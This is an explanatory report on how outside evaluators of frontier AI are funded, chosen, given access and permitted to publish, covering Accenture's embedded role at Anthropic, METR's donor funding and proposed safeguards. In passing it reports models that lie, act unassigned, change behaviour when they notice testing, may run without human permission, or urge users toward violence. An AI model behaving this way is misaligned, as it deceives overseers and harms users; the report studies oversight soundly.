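# Payment and assignment schemes for independent evaluators of frontier AI

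## How frontier AI evaluators are paid, chosen and given access today

Independent evaluators of frontier AI are outside organisations that test advanced AI models or check their developers' safety practices. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They test their own models before release, and several also let outside groups test them. The developer usually chooses the group and decides what it may see, and in some cases pays for the work.

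Few people outside the industry took much interest in the arrangement until the late summer of 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that on 29 September six American companies signed a voluntary document at the White House that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Some states had already acted. Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028, and California has created an official status for evaluators. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), it was still unsettled in October who should fund the evaluators, how much they may see and whom they should report to.

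### Evaluations, audits and system cards

An evaluation is a test of a model, in which researchers typically give it a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure capabilities, such as hacking into a network or planning a biology experiment. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things that nobody assigned, and others test whether the developer's safeguards hold. The results can change what a developer does. A developer that finds strong hacking ability may train the model to refuse certain requests, and one that finds its model lying may disclose this or postpone the release.

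In the proposal *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), an audit is a third party's verification of a developer's claims against stated standards, using non-public information. An auditor might read internal records to check whether a company ran the tests it had promised to run. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses "audit" more broadly, for any formal evaluation process. The narrower meaning is more useful for discussing access, because an auditor needs the company's documents and staff, while a tester mainly needs the model.

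Developers publish many evaluation results in a system card, a report they write to accompany a new model. These cards sometimes contain little detail about how the results were obtained.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own industry body, says outside evaluators can confirm a company's claims, use independent methods and supply expertise the company lacks. Outsiders can also keep their tests secret. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models on biology, has a set of tasks that it shares with nobody, so it can check whether a model's good score on other tasks reflects real ability or earlier exposure to the questions. Reuel et al. (2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued at release with 183 later evaluation sources, all on social impacts such as bias and environmental harm. The outsiders covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously, but only the developers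 could report with authority on where the training data came from or what the model cost to run, so outsiders still need the company's cooperation.

Two problems can make tests of AI models inaccurate, whether they are run by independent evaluators or the developer's own staff, and changing who pays will not solve either. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR that results are hard to extend beyond the specific settings of a test. Models may also notice that they are being tested and change their behaviour.

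### Four ways to influence a result

Developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). These powers can be grouped into four controls: payment, selection of the evaluator, access to models and information, and publication. The choice of what to assess falls under both selection and access, since a developer can set the scope when it hires an evaluator or narrow it later by what it supplies. A developer can use any of these controls to shape the outcome without asking for a false finding.

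Payment influences evaluators mostly through their hope of being hired again. SecureBio asks companies to cover its costs in some engagements and takes nothing in others, and its rules forbid any funding that depends on the results. This rules out a crude bribe but not the interest in being hired again, and Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators have a reason to be lenient when developers can shop around. An evaluator may also have a financial interest through another part of its business. Accenture, the consulting firm that is to place evaluators inside Anthropic, also promotes Anthropic's products to other companies. In Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie take the collapse of Enron, an energy company on which its auditor Arthur Andersen had come to depend, as proof that financial dependence undermines oversight. Credit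 rating agencies are the other standard example. Before the 2008 crisis, they gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities while being paid by the banks that sold them, which could go to a rival agency for a better rating.

A developer that chooses its own evaluators can skew what gets reported, even if every evaluator is scrupulous. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would work with government agencies and "select AI safety organizations", which it chose itself, to test Astra, then its forthcoming flagship model. Hypothetically, a developer worried about its model's hacking ability could invite three groups of biologists and no security specialists, and their reports would be accurate but would not cover hacking. The field is small enough for such choices to matter. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed verifiers, estimates that it has a few dozen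 organisations worldwide. Many people in the field know one another. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the people they assess. This would still be true if someone other than the developer chose the evaluators.

Evaluators complain most about access. Before Astra's release, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the model. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and in the end had four. SecureBio works under AEF-1, a voluntary standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes the standard as a set of minimum conditions on model access, on pay that depends on results, and on recusal. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. With fewer days, an evaluator makes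 fewer attempts and can truthfully report that it found no dangerous ability, even if one would have shown up in the third week.

Developers set other terms of access besides time. When SecureBio tested two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, OpenAI switched off the filter that blocks dangerous biological content. With the filter on, the scores would have reflected the filter as well as the model's knowledge, and could have been lower. Switching it off made the test more informative, but the decision was still OpenAI's. In its report on a later model, *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio thanks OpenAI for the opportunity and says it looks forward to further engagement with developers. This is ordinary courtesy, but it also suggests that SecureBio works at the developers' invitation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures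 Project, says more bluntly that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

Evaluators also learn by talking to employees, but this source of information is easily lost. CNBC reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three people for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Evaluators who rely on interviews will learn less if staff are afraid to talk to them.

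The last control, publication, covers both what an evaluator may publish and which findings the developer presents to readers. For example, OpenAI's launch announcement gave Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, as 99.99%, and the company pointed out that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, had independently measured 99.9%. Fortune (2026) noted that that figure came from a particularly powerful set-up. Even an honestly measured score can mislead readers who don't know about the set-up behind it.

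SecureBio shows its reports to the developer before publishing them so that the company can identify confidential business information for removal. SecureBio's rules bar the company from using this review to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. A contract that gave the developer a wider right of redaction would not change the evaluator's analysis, but the public would see less of it.

Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers often have an interest in making their models look dangerous, because a frightening result about what a model can do also advertises how capable it is. Developers can amplify such results through the access they give evaluators and what they feature in system cards. If he is right, findings about failed safeguards and broken promises are more at risk of suppression than findings about raw capability.

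### What is known about the funders

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), is the broadest attempt to trace this funding. It links every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. The other 166 or so came from elsewhere, about two per card.

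The same outside organisations work with multiple developers, and some receive money from the developers they help to evaluate. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports these organisations. The study finds that funding is significantly more concentrated than it would be if money were allocated at random. With so few funders, an evaluator that loses one has few alternatives, even if none of its money comes from a developer.

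The study's main limit is that it covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. Undisclosed grants and contracts are missing, so developer money may play a larger part than the map suggests. Developers also decide what to publish in their system cards, so the count leaves out any outside test they chose not to cite. The 68% therefore describes the evaluations that companies reported, which may differ from those that took place. The count also does not weight evaluations, so a quick benchmark run and a month of expert probing may each appear as one entry.

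Evidence from Staufer and colleagues suggests that evaluators and developers disclose very little about evaluators' access, selection and pay. In the first version of their paper, they scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside groups, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). Reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluation covered but 0.35 on access and resources. They averaged 0.15 on "integrity", which means disclosure of how the evaluators were chosen and paid, with three reports giving minimal information and the other seventeen giving none. The scores measure only disclosure, so readers can't tell whether a report with a zero came from a sound arrangement. Some evaluators now disclose considerably more under AEF-1, which is how the four business days on Astra became public.

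### Why access matters even without a fee

A simple calculation helps to separate the pull of money from the pull of access. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measurement. Suppose an evaluator has an adverse finding and is free to publish it. By publishing, it expects to lose

p × n × (F + A)

where p is the chance that the developer then drops it, n is the number of years of further work it had expected, F is the yearly fee and A is the yearly value of access. Access has a value of its own because it allows research that nobody else can do, and because a group that tests unreleased models finds it easier to attract staff and donors. On these terms alone, publishing pays only if it brings the evaluator more, in reputation or in service to its mission, than this expected loss.

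If p is 25%, n is four years, F is $2 million and A is $1 million, the expected loss is 0.25 × 4 × $3 million, or $3 million. If the evaluator refuses all fees, F is zero and the expected loss falls to 0.25 × 4 × $1 million, or $1 million. Refusing fees changes the decision if publication is worth between $1 million and $3 million to the evaluator. If publication is worth less than $1 million, the evaluator loses less by staying silent, even without fees.

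METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, is close to the case where F is zero. It works with unreleased models and has free use of computing power, but says it otherwise takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this access and computing power give it a reason to maintain a "cordial relationship" with the companies.

The formula is crude. It treats the developer's reaction as all or nothing, when a company can also respond with a shorter testing window next time. It also takes p as fixed, though a developer may hold back from publicly dropping a critic because doing so invites suspicion, and on Leicht's argument p could be close to zero for an alarming capability result. And people who choose this work often care about more than their organisation's income. Still, the formula shows that its terms call for different remedies. Payment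 by someone other than the developer removes F, and a legal right of access removes A. If someone other than the developer assigns evaluators, p should fall, because the developer can no longer drop them. None of these remedies helps if the developer can block the report, since the evaluator then never reaches the decision.

Four questions therefore apply to any scheme for outside evaluation:

- Who pays the evaluator, and can the payer stop?
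- Who chooses the evaluator for a given developer or model?
- Who grants access to the model and to the company's information, and on what terms?
- Who controls publication, including what comes out of the report before the public reads it?

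## Payment by the developer: Accenture at Anthropic

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to place evaluators inside Anthropic. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that this kind of funding should eventually come from another source.

### What the companies agreed

Faculty, a British AI business that Accenture bought earlier in the year, will lead the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will evaluate models, red-team them (deliberately try to make them misbehave), test safeguards, and assess alignment (whether the models behave as Anthropic intends). Its staff will be embedded evaluators, working inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's.

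Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That figure is not the price of the evaluations, which Accenture's press release does not give. Anthropic says the money will build capacity in evaluation, while Accenture says it will go to "AI safety", which could cover much more.

A billion dollars over five years, or $200 million a year, would be an enormous sum for evaluating one developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with great uncertainty, that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and that an audit with continuous access would cost several million dollars a year. At $5 million each, $200 million would cover forty continuous audits. The figure makes more sense as the cost of building a new line of business. The agreement is non-exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*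 quotes Anthropic as saying that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly because of the "importance and urgency of this work", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", a position it had already taken in a policy framework in June. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that until such sources exist, Anthropic plans to use different evaluators under different funding arrangements and is discussing a pilot with METR, which would use its own money.

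Urgency is a fair reason for Anthropic to pay now, since a pooled fund needs rival companies to agree and government money usually needs legislation or a budget. But Anthropic could have paid an evaluator with no other stake in its products, so urgency doesn't explain why it chose a business partner. Anthropic also decides what access to grant, and it acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

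### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture was already a customer of Anthropic and a partner in selling its products. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, its family of models (Anthropic, 2025). Tens of thousands of Accenture's programmers were to get Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Accenture is now Anthropic's largest deployment of Claude Code, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Accenture also helps other companies adopt Claude, and the two planned to develop products together for fields including finance, health care and the public sector, according to CIO&Leader's *Accenture and Anthropic Launch Multi-Year Partnership to Drive Enterprise AI Innovation*.

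Szkutak (2025), in *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership*, reported that this commercial agreement runs for three years and that the companies did not disclose its value. Renewal would therefore come up around the end of 2028, less than halfway through the five years of planned investment in evaluation. Accenture could then be negotiating over its Claude business while its staff were deciding how to describe Claude's faults.

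Marc Warner holds posts on both sides of the firm, as chief executive of Faculty and chief technology officer of Accenture. When Accenture agreed to buy Faculty, Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) reported that he would take the Accenture post. Accenture's press release on the evaluation work mentions no barrier between Faculty and the group that promotes Claude.

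A business relationship like this can matter more to an evaluator than the evaluation fee. Tech Policy Press points out that Enron's auditor also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees, so it stood to lose more than the audit.

The formula for the cost of an adverse finding, p × n × (F + A), can be extended to cover such cases. Let B be the yearly profit from other business with the developer, and let D be the sales lost because an adverse finding makes the evaluator's own clients wary of the product. The expected loss becomes

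p × n × (F + A + B) + D

D lies outside the bracket because it can occur even if the developer doesn't retaliate. If a report found that Claude leaked confidential data, a bank might cancel a Claude project with Accenture even if Anthropic accepted the criticism.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that p is 10%, n is three years, and D is $50 million, and that Accenture makes a yearly profit of $20 million from the evaluation and $100 million from its other Claude business. Leaving aside the value of access, the expected loss is 0.1 × 3 × $120 million + $50 million, or $86 million. If a government or a pooled fund took over the fee and Anthropic could no longer withdraw it, the loss would fall only to $80 million, so changing who pays for the evaluation does very little to reduce the expected loss for an evaluator like this.

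Accenture's business also gives it a reason to look hard for faults. If Claude failed badly at a hospital where Accenture had installed it, the hospital might well blame Accenture. Accenture therefore has a motive to find problems early and have Anthropic fix them, though a weaker motive to publish them.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter. It states that embedded evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers. On an ordinary reading, Accenture does not meet this condition, though the answer depends on how one measures significance. Accenture's Claude business may be a small part of its annual revenue of about $70 billion, but its Claude Code deployment is Anthropic's largest, which is hard to call insignificant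 for Anthropic.

### The companies' case for Accenture

Anthropic's main argument is that Accenture knows how businesses and governments use AI and will bring that knowledge to its evaluations. Julie Sweet, Accenture's chief executive, likewise said that safety requires an understanding of real-world use as well as technical skill. The argument is plausible for some risks. A model may behave well in a laboratory test but badly once a company connects it to customer records and payment systems, and a firm that regularly makes such connections should know where they go wrong. That experience is less useful for judging whether a model could assist with a biological weapon.

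The second argument is that, as part of Accenture, Warner's company could work at a scale that he said would "genuinely move the industry". Accenture has about 799,000 staff, and Faculty had about 400 when Accenture agreed to buy it. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI. Faculty alone has roughly as many staff, but only some of them will be testing models because it also builds AI systems for clients. Accenture says Faculty has already tested models for some of the leading developers.

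Accenture's size also gives it some financial independence. A small nonprofit might have to lay off staff if it lost Anthropic's fee, but the loss would hardly affect Accenture. Accenture's financial exposure to Anthropic comes from the rest of its Claude business.

### Safeguards for when the developer pays

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes several safeguards for auditors, some of which also appear in the AEF-1 standard. The table compares the safeguards with the four controls.

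| Safeguard | Controls it touches | Controls it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fees that do not depend on results | Payment, within one contract | Selection, access, publication |
| Limit on revenue from one client | Payment | Selection, access, publication |
| Separation from consulting and other services | Payment by other routes | Selection, access, publication |
| Ban on equity in the developer | Payment, in the form of share gains | Selection among eligible evaluators, access, publication |
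| Disclosure of ties and terms | None directly; it lets readers see how the developer used them | All four |
| Cooling-off periods between jobs | Selection, by excluding recent staff; payment, in the form of a future salary | Access, publication |
| Standard contract terms | Access and publication, by setting a minimum | Payment, the final choice of evaluator |

A ban on fees that depend on results is the easiest of these to adopt. Both AEF-1 and the September letter include one. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls it insufficient on its own, because an auditor can still hope to be hired again. Accenture could comply fully and still have its larger interest in Claude. Separating auditing from consulting addresses that interest directly, and the paper asks for strict boundaries between the two.

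Many of the people qualified to audit frontier developers used to work for one and still hold its shares, which they can't easily sell while the company is private. A complete ban on holding equity might leave too few auditors, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company under audit and that everyone else on the team disclose what they hold. Indirect holdings need separate rules, since an ordinary index fund may include a company that owns part of a developer.

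Cooling-off periods can also leave too few qualified auditors. They require someone who leaves a developer to wait before auditing it, and an auditor to wait before taking a job there. Where a long wait would exclude too many experts, the paper proposes letting recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, under a lead auditor without such ties. It acknowledges that the subcontractor could do all the real work, with the lead auditor in charge only in name. One partial remedy is to require lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

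Disclosure lets readers give a report less weight if they know who paid for it. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests public registers of auditors' affiliations and holdings. Accenture's main relationships are already public. Disclosure would add most if it covered the amounts, because readers cannot currently compare Accenture's evaluation fee with its profit from deploying Claude.

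Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the Forum, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Cooling-off periods would cover the recent jobs and some of the offers. He also objects that AEF-1 cannot stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation, and *Frontier AI Auditing* largely agrees. Standard contract terms could guarantee an evaluator enough time and information during one engagement, and make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient evaluator, but they would not oblige a developer to invite the same evaluator back.

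### How a revenue limit would work

In other industries, a firm's dependence on one client usually becomes a concern when that client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. *Frontier AI Auditing* doesn't settle on a figure for AI, but suggests that the threshold may have to be higher because there are so few frontier developers.

Take an evaluator with a budget of $20 million, equal to its income, and one client that pays $6 million of it, or 30%. A regulator then imposes a cap of 15%. The evaluator might expect to comply by cutting the client's payment to $3 million, but if nobody replaces the lost money its income falls to $17 million, and $3 million is still 17.6% of that. It has three ways to reach 15%:

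| Case | Client pays | Other income | Total | Client's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cap | $6.0m | $14.0m | $20.0m | 30% |
| Lost money not replaced | $2.47m | $14.0m | $16.47m | 15% |
| Lost money replaced | $3.0m | $17.0m | $20.0m | 15% |
| Client's payment kept, other income raised | $6.0m | $34.0m | $40.0m | 15% |

If other funders replace the money, losing this client would cost the evaluator 15% of its budget instead of 30%, which is a real gain in independence. If they don't, the evaluator has to shrink by almost a fifth, in a field already short of staff. Either way, the client still decides whether to rehire the evaluator, what to show it and what the contract lets it publish.

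A cap on the share of income from each client also doesn't limit an evaluator's dependence on the industry. If six developers each paid 15% of its income, the evaluator would comply with the cap while receiving 90% of its money from the companies it tests. It could risk offending one developer but might be slow to publish something that embarrassed them all.

Accenture would never reach the cap. Fifteen per cent of its $70 billion revenue is $10.5 billion, and even if Anthropic's whole planned investment went to Accenture, it would come to about 0.3% of revenue a year. A regulator could apply the limit to Faculty alone, but otherwise the rule favours large firms with many other sources of income. As *Frontier AI Auditing* points out, an auditor can stay below a threshold more easily if it also does other kinds of work. These firms are also the most likely to have a consulting business that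 depends on the developer, so a revenue limit needs to be combined with a rule on other services.

*Frontier AI Auditing* accepts payment by the developer at only the first two of its four levels of assurance, meaning the confidence that an audit can justify. At the second level, which it recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor needs cooling-off periods, diversified revenue and disclosed terms. At the third, auditors can interview all relevant staff and examine any system or decision, and the money must come from someone other than the company under audit. Anthropic has promised its embedded evaluators access that begins to resemble the third level, but it is paying Accenture itself. The paper doesn't recommend a specific alternative to payment by the developer, because evidence on the options is thin, but it calls for progress towards one by the end of 2026.

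## Philanthropic funding: METR and other evaluators that refuse developers' money

Some evaluators already get most of their money from outside the industry. The best known is METR, which studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Nearly all its income comes from donations, so a developer can't punish it by withholding fees. But donors also have power over the evaluators they fund, and critics point out that some of the field's largest donors have personal or financial ties to Anthropic.

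### METR's rules on money

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. METR's *Featured Research* includes among these its tests of new models and its reviews of developers' own risk reports. METR also says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations "made by or at the direction of" frontier developers' employees. This wording also covers gifts that an employee asks a relative or a foundation to make.

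METR does accept model access and large numbers of free tokens, the units of text by which developers measure and charge for use. It uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so developers are covering a cost that donors would otherwise have to pay. METR also takes some public money. It lists the UK AI Security Institute among its funders, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss of control.

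As worded, the rule on donations covers employees, so an outside investor in Anthropic, or a former OpenAI researcher who kept their shares, could apparently still give. The rule also may not cover gifts made through pooled funds. METR's donors include funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which collect gifts and decide where to send them. If an Anthropic employee gave to such a fund and its managers then chose METR, the employee would not have directed the gift. METR's longer conflict of interest policy may deal with these cases.

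METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. NPR describes one such disclosure, in which METR said it worked out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. Some people on the project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Under its policy, METR weighs an evaluator's skills against possible bias, so it might keep someone with such a tie on a project if few others could do the work.

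METR is less open about amounts. It names many of its donors but not how much each gave, so its list does not show what share of its budget comes from its largest donor. METR sorts information about funding, among other subjects, into six levels of confidentiality, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

### From $13.6 million to $71 million

METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Contributions were 99.7% of its revenue, and the rest was investment income. METR reported no revenue from "program services", the category for fees that a nonprofit earns from its work. This is consistent with its claim that developers don't pay it, but a gift from a developer would count as a contribution, and the summary doesn't break contributions down by donor.

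On 14 August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months (METR, *Updates*). CNBC (2026) compared this with the $13.6 million in contributions that METR recorded for 2024, but the figures are not directly comparable because commitments are promises that donors may pay over several years.

The growth is still large. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of research could make good use of about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all. It then raised nearly five times that total, though its plans are now wider and include investigating AI incidents and tracking how much AI speeds up AI development.

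Pay made up about half of METR's $8.2 million of spending in 2024. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that developers' arguments for the safety of their models are becoming more complex, so METR needs staff who might otherwise work for a developer and has to compete to hire them. The highest salary that METR itself paid to anyone listed on its 2024 return was about $244,000. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, credits donors with helping METR hire from top PhD programmes and move some contractors into full-time jobs. METR still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October.

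### What other evaluators accept

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety and tests models, accepts limited funding from AI developers. Its rules, set out in *We are committed to transparency*, allow no more than 10% of its annual revenue to come from for-profit AI developers or charities acting for them. The cap covers all developers together, so, unlike a cap on each client, it limits FAR.AI's dependence on the whole industry.

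Where practical, FAR.AI charges for-profit developers market rates so that it doesn't subsidise private companies. That concern is a fair objection to METR's approach, because when METR tests a model for free, its donors pay for work that a very rich company could easily afford. METR responds that independent funding helps keep its research accurate and lets it choose the most promising questions.

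Transluce, a nonprofit research group that also evaluates models, said in a fundraising appeal that earned revenue made up about 20% of its funding and that it wanted to build this into a sustainable business. The appeal said donations would let it keep putting the public interest first "even when commercial incentives diverge". Earning more would make Transluce less dependent on donors but more dependent on customers. If those customers include developers, Transluce would take on some of the dependence that METR avoids.

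The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes audits but doesn't conduct them. It still needs funders, but it doesn't need audit contracts or early access to models, so a developer has less to withhold from it after a critical report.

### What donors can and cannot replace

Donations can replace a developer's fees and also pay for research that a developer would be unlikely to buy. METR's *Why donate?* cites a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped them. A company that sells such tools would have had little reason to commission the trial.

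Donors also supported METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR concluded that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without human permission or knowledge, but could not have hidden a large operation from an active company investigation. An evaluator paid by one of the four companies might have hesitated to publish this, though reporting on all four together may also have made the finding easier to publish than singling one out.

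METR can test unreleased models only while their developers choose to let it, and donations don't change that. The essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, from the newsletter Inside the Black Box, praises METR for diversifying its donors but argues that this only shifted the problem from funding to access.

Donors also influence which evaluators exist and what they test. Founders Pledge, which runs a donor fund, gave FAR.AI $500,000 to test whether AI models manipulate people, and Apart Research $200,000 for a six-month task force on the same subject. It chose the subject because the European AI Office had a mandate to enforce safety standards but lacked the capacity. FAR.AI had already found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused when asked directly. According to Founders Pledge, Google then cut the model's compliance on such topics by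 more than 50 percentage points. The result suggests that Founders Pledge chose well, but a group with a good idea may never start work if no donor likes the idea.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has more influence than most philanthropic funders. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, it expected to give away about $1 billion in 2026 and planned to recruit founders for new organisations where it saw gaps. The founder of Coordinal Research, a safety project, described the field as having "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Coefficient had turned down his request for $1 million, which gave him a reason to be critical but also put him in a good position to know how few other funders there are.

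### Donors with ties to developers

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient has directed about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, or 30% to 40% of all traceable funding. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Good Ventures, the philanthropic vehicle of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The estimate is shaky, because the same essay later gives $336 million as Coefficient's spending on all causes since 2011. There is less doubt that funding is concentrated, since the ICML study also found this among evaluators, and Coefficient itself has argued in a post that AI safety needs more funders.

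The essay's main example of a conflict is Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, and he joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. Before he worked there, he wrote in an online discussion that his wife had made a pledge, which was not legally binding, to give 80% of her Anthropic shares to charity. He said she did not then plan to part with all her shares, partly because they carried voting rights. He also argued that a conflict of interest shouldn't exclude people from advising on AI standards, and that employees of AI companies had a more direct conflict than his.

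The essay's author found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants, but objected that no mechanism prevents such influence. Coefficient's conflict rules bar staff from trading in companies on a restricted list or trading on inside information, and its legal team reviews other conflicts. These rules would do little about a co-founder who now works elsewhere, and a ban on trading doesn't require anyone to sell shares they already own.

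This connection is weak for METR. METR does not name Coefficient among its donors, although Open Philanthropy gave about $1.5 million to METR's predecessor in 2022, according to the essay.

A second connection is closer to METR. According to the essay, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 and backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR lists that fund's recommendations among its sources of support. If this is right, an investor in Anthropic may be helping to pay for tests of Anthropic's models without breaking METR's rule on employees.

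According to the same essay, Tallinn is also the main funder of SaferAI, a group that rates developers' safety practices, and an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first, but it has lowered the company's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. The downgrades are evidence that an investor's donations don't simply buy good marks, but they can't show whether SaferAI would have been harsher with a different funder.

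Money from developers' shares could soon matter much more. In January 2026, Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which could come to $37.8 billion by the essay's estimate, but they named no recipients. METR's rule bars it from taking such gifts directly while the founders work at Anthropic. An evaluator without that rule could accept them, but if it then published a damaging report on Anthropic, it might reduce the value of donations it receives later.

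### How long donors' money lasts

An evaluator funded by donations can promise future work only for as long as it expects to have money. With a two-year grant, it can commit to testing models released in those two years, if developers give it access. By the second year it will be asking for a renewal, and staff with offers from developers may leave before the donor decides. It can't credibly promise to track a developer's safety practices for five years, the length of Accenture's agreement with Anthropic.

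Income from grants can also be very uneven. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives Redwood Research's revenue as $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. The drop may reflect accounting rather than a loss of donors, because American nonprofits often record all of a multi-year grant in the year when the donor promises it. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its remaining $6.5 million in assets would have paid for just over two more years at that rate. METR had $5.4 million in net assets at the end of 2024, enough for only about eight months' spending.

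An endowment would commit funding for much longer. The evaluator would invest a gift and live on the returns, so a donor who disliked a report couldn't cut off its funding. But the gift would have to be very large. If an evaluator can safely spend 4% of its endowment each year, $71 million would provide about $2.8 million a year, roughly a third of what METR spent in 2024. To cover all of that spending indefinitely, METR would have needed about $206 million. The choice of investments would also matter, because an endowment held in Anthropic shares would give the evaluator a stake in Anthropic's success.

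Support from several donors costs less to arrange and protects against the loss of any one of them. Suppose an evaluator receives $20 million a year from one donor, who has a 20% chance of leaving (these numbers are invented). Its expected loss is $4 million, and it has a 20% chance of losing all its funding. If five donors each give $4 million and each has a 20% chance of leaving, the expected loss is still $4 million. But if they decide independently, the chance of losing all five is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about one in 3,000.

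An evaluator with several donors can promise to keep running if one leaves, though perhaps with fewer staff. The promise is weaker if the donors follow the same adviser or hold shares in the same developer, because they may all leave together. A pooled fund also protects an evaluator when individual donors leave, but the fund's managers can still stop supporting the evaluator.

FAR.AI, an evaluator with several donors, said in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that it would use their grants to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. The extra staff would let it do more work, but it would also have a larger payroll to meet when the grants ran out.

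## Access without payment: the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR takes no fees, so a developer's main leverage over it is access. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give METR and several other evaluators much deeper access than outsiders usually get, and the parties published many of the terms. METR and Transluce do this work unpaid, so their terms show how much control a developer keeps without a fee to withhold.

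### The September pledges

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same commitment for his company that day. Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", and critics have held OpenAI to that phrase ever since.

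Anthropic said in September that such access would let evaluators watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk directly to employees.

Deeper access would be of limited use to the public if the developer still controlled publication. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without accepting a fee, but it could not publish its post about the results without approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team.

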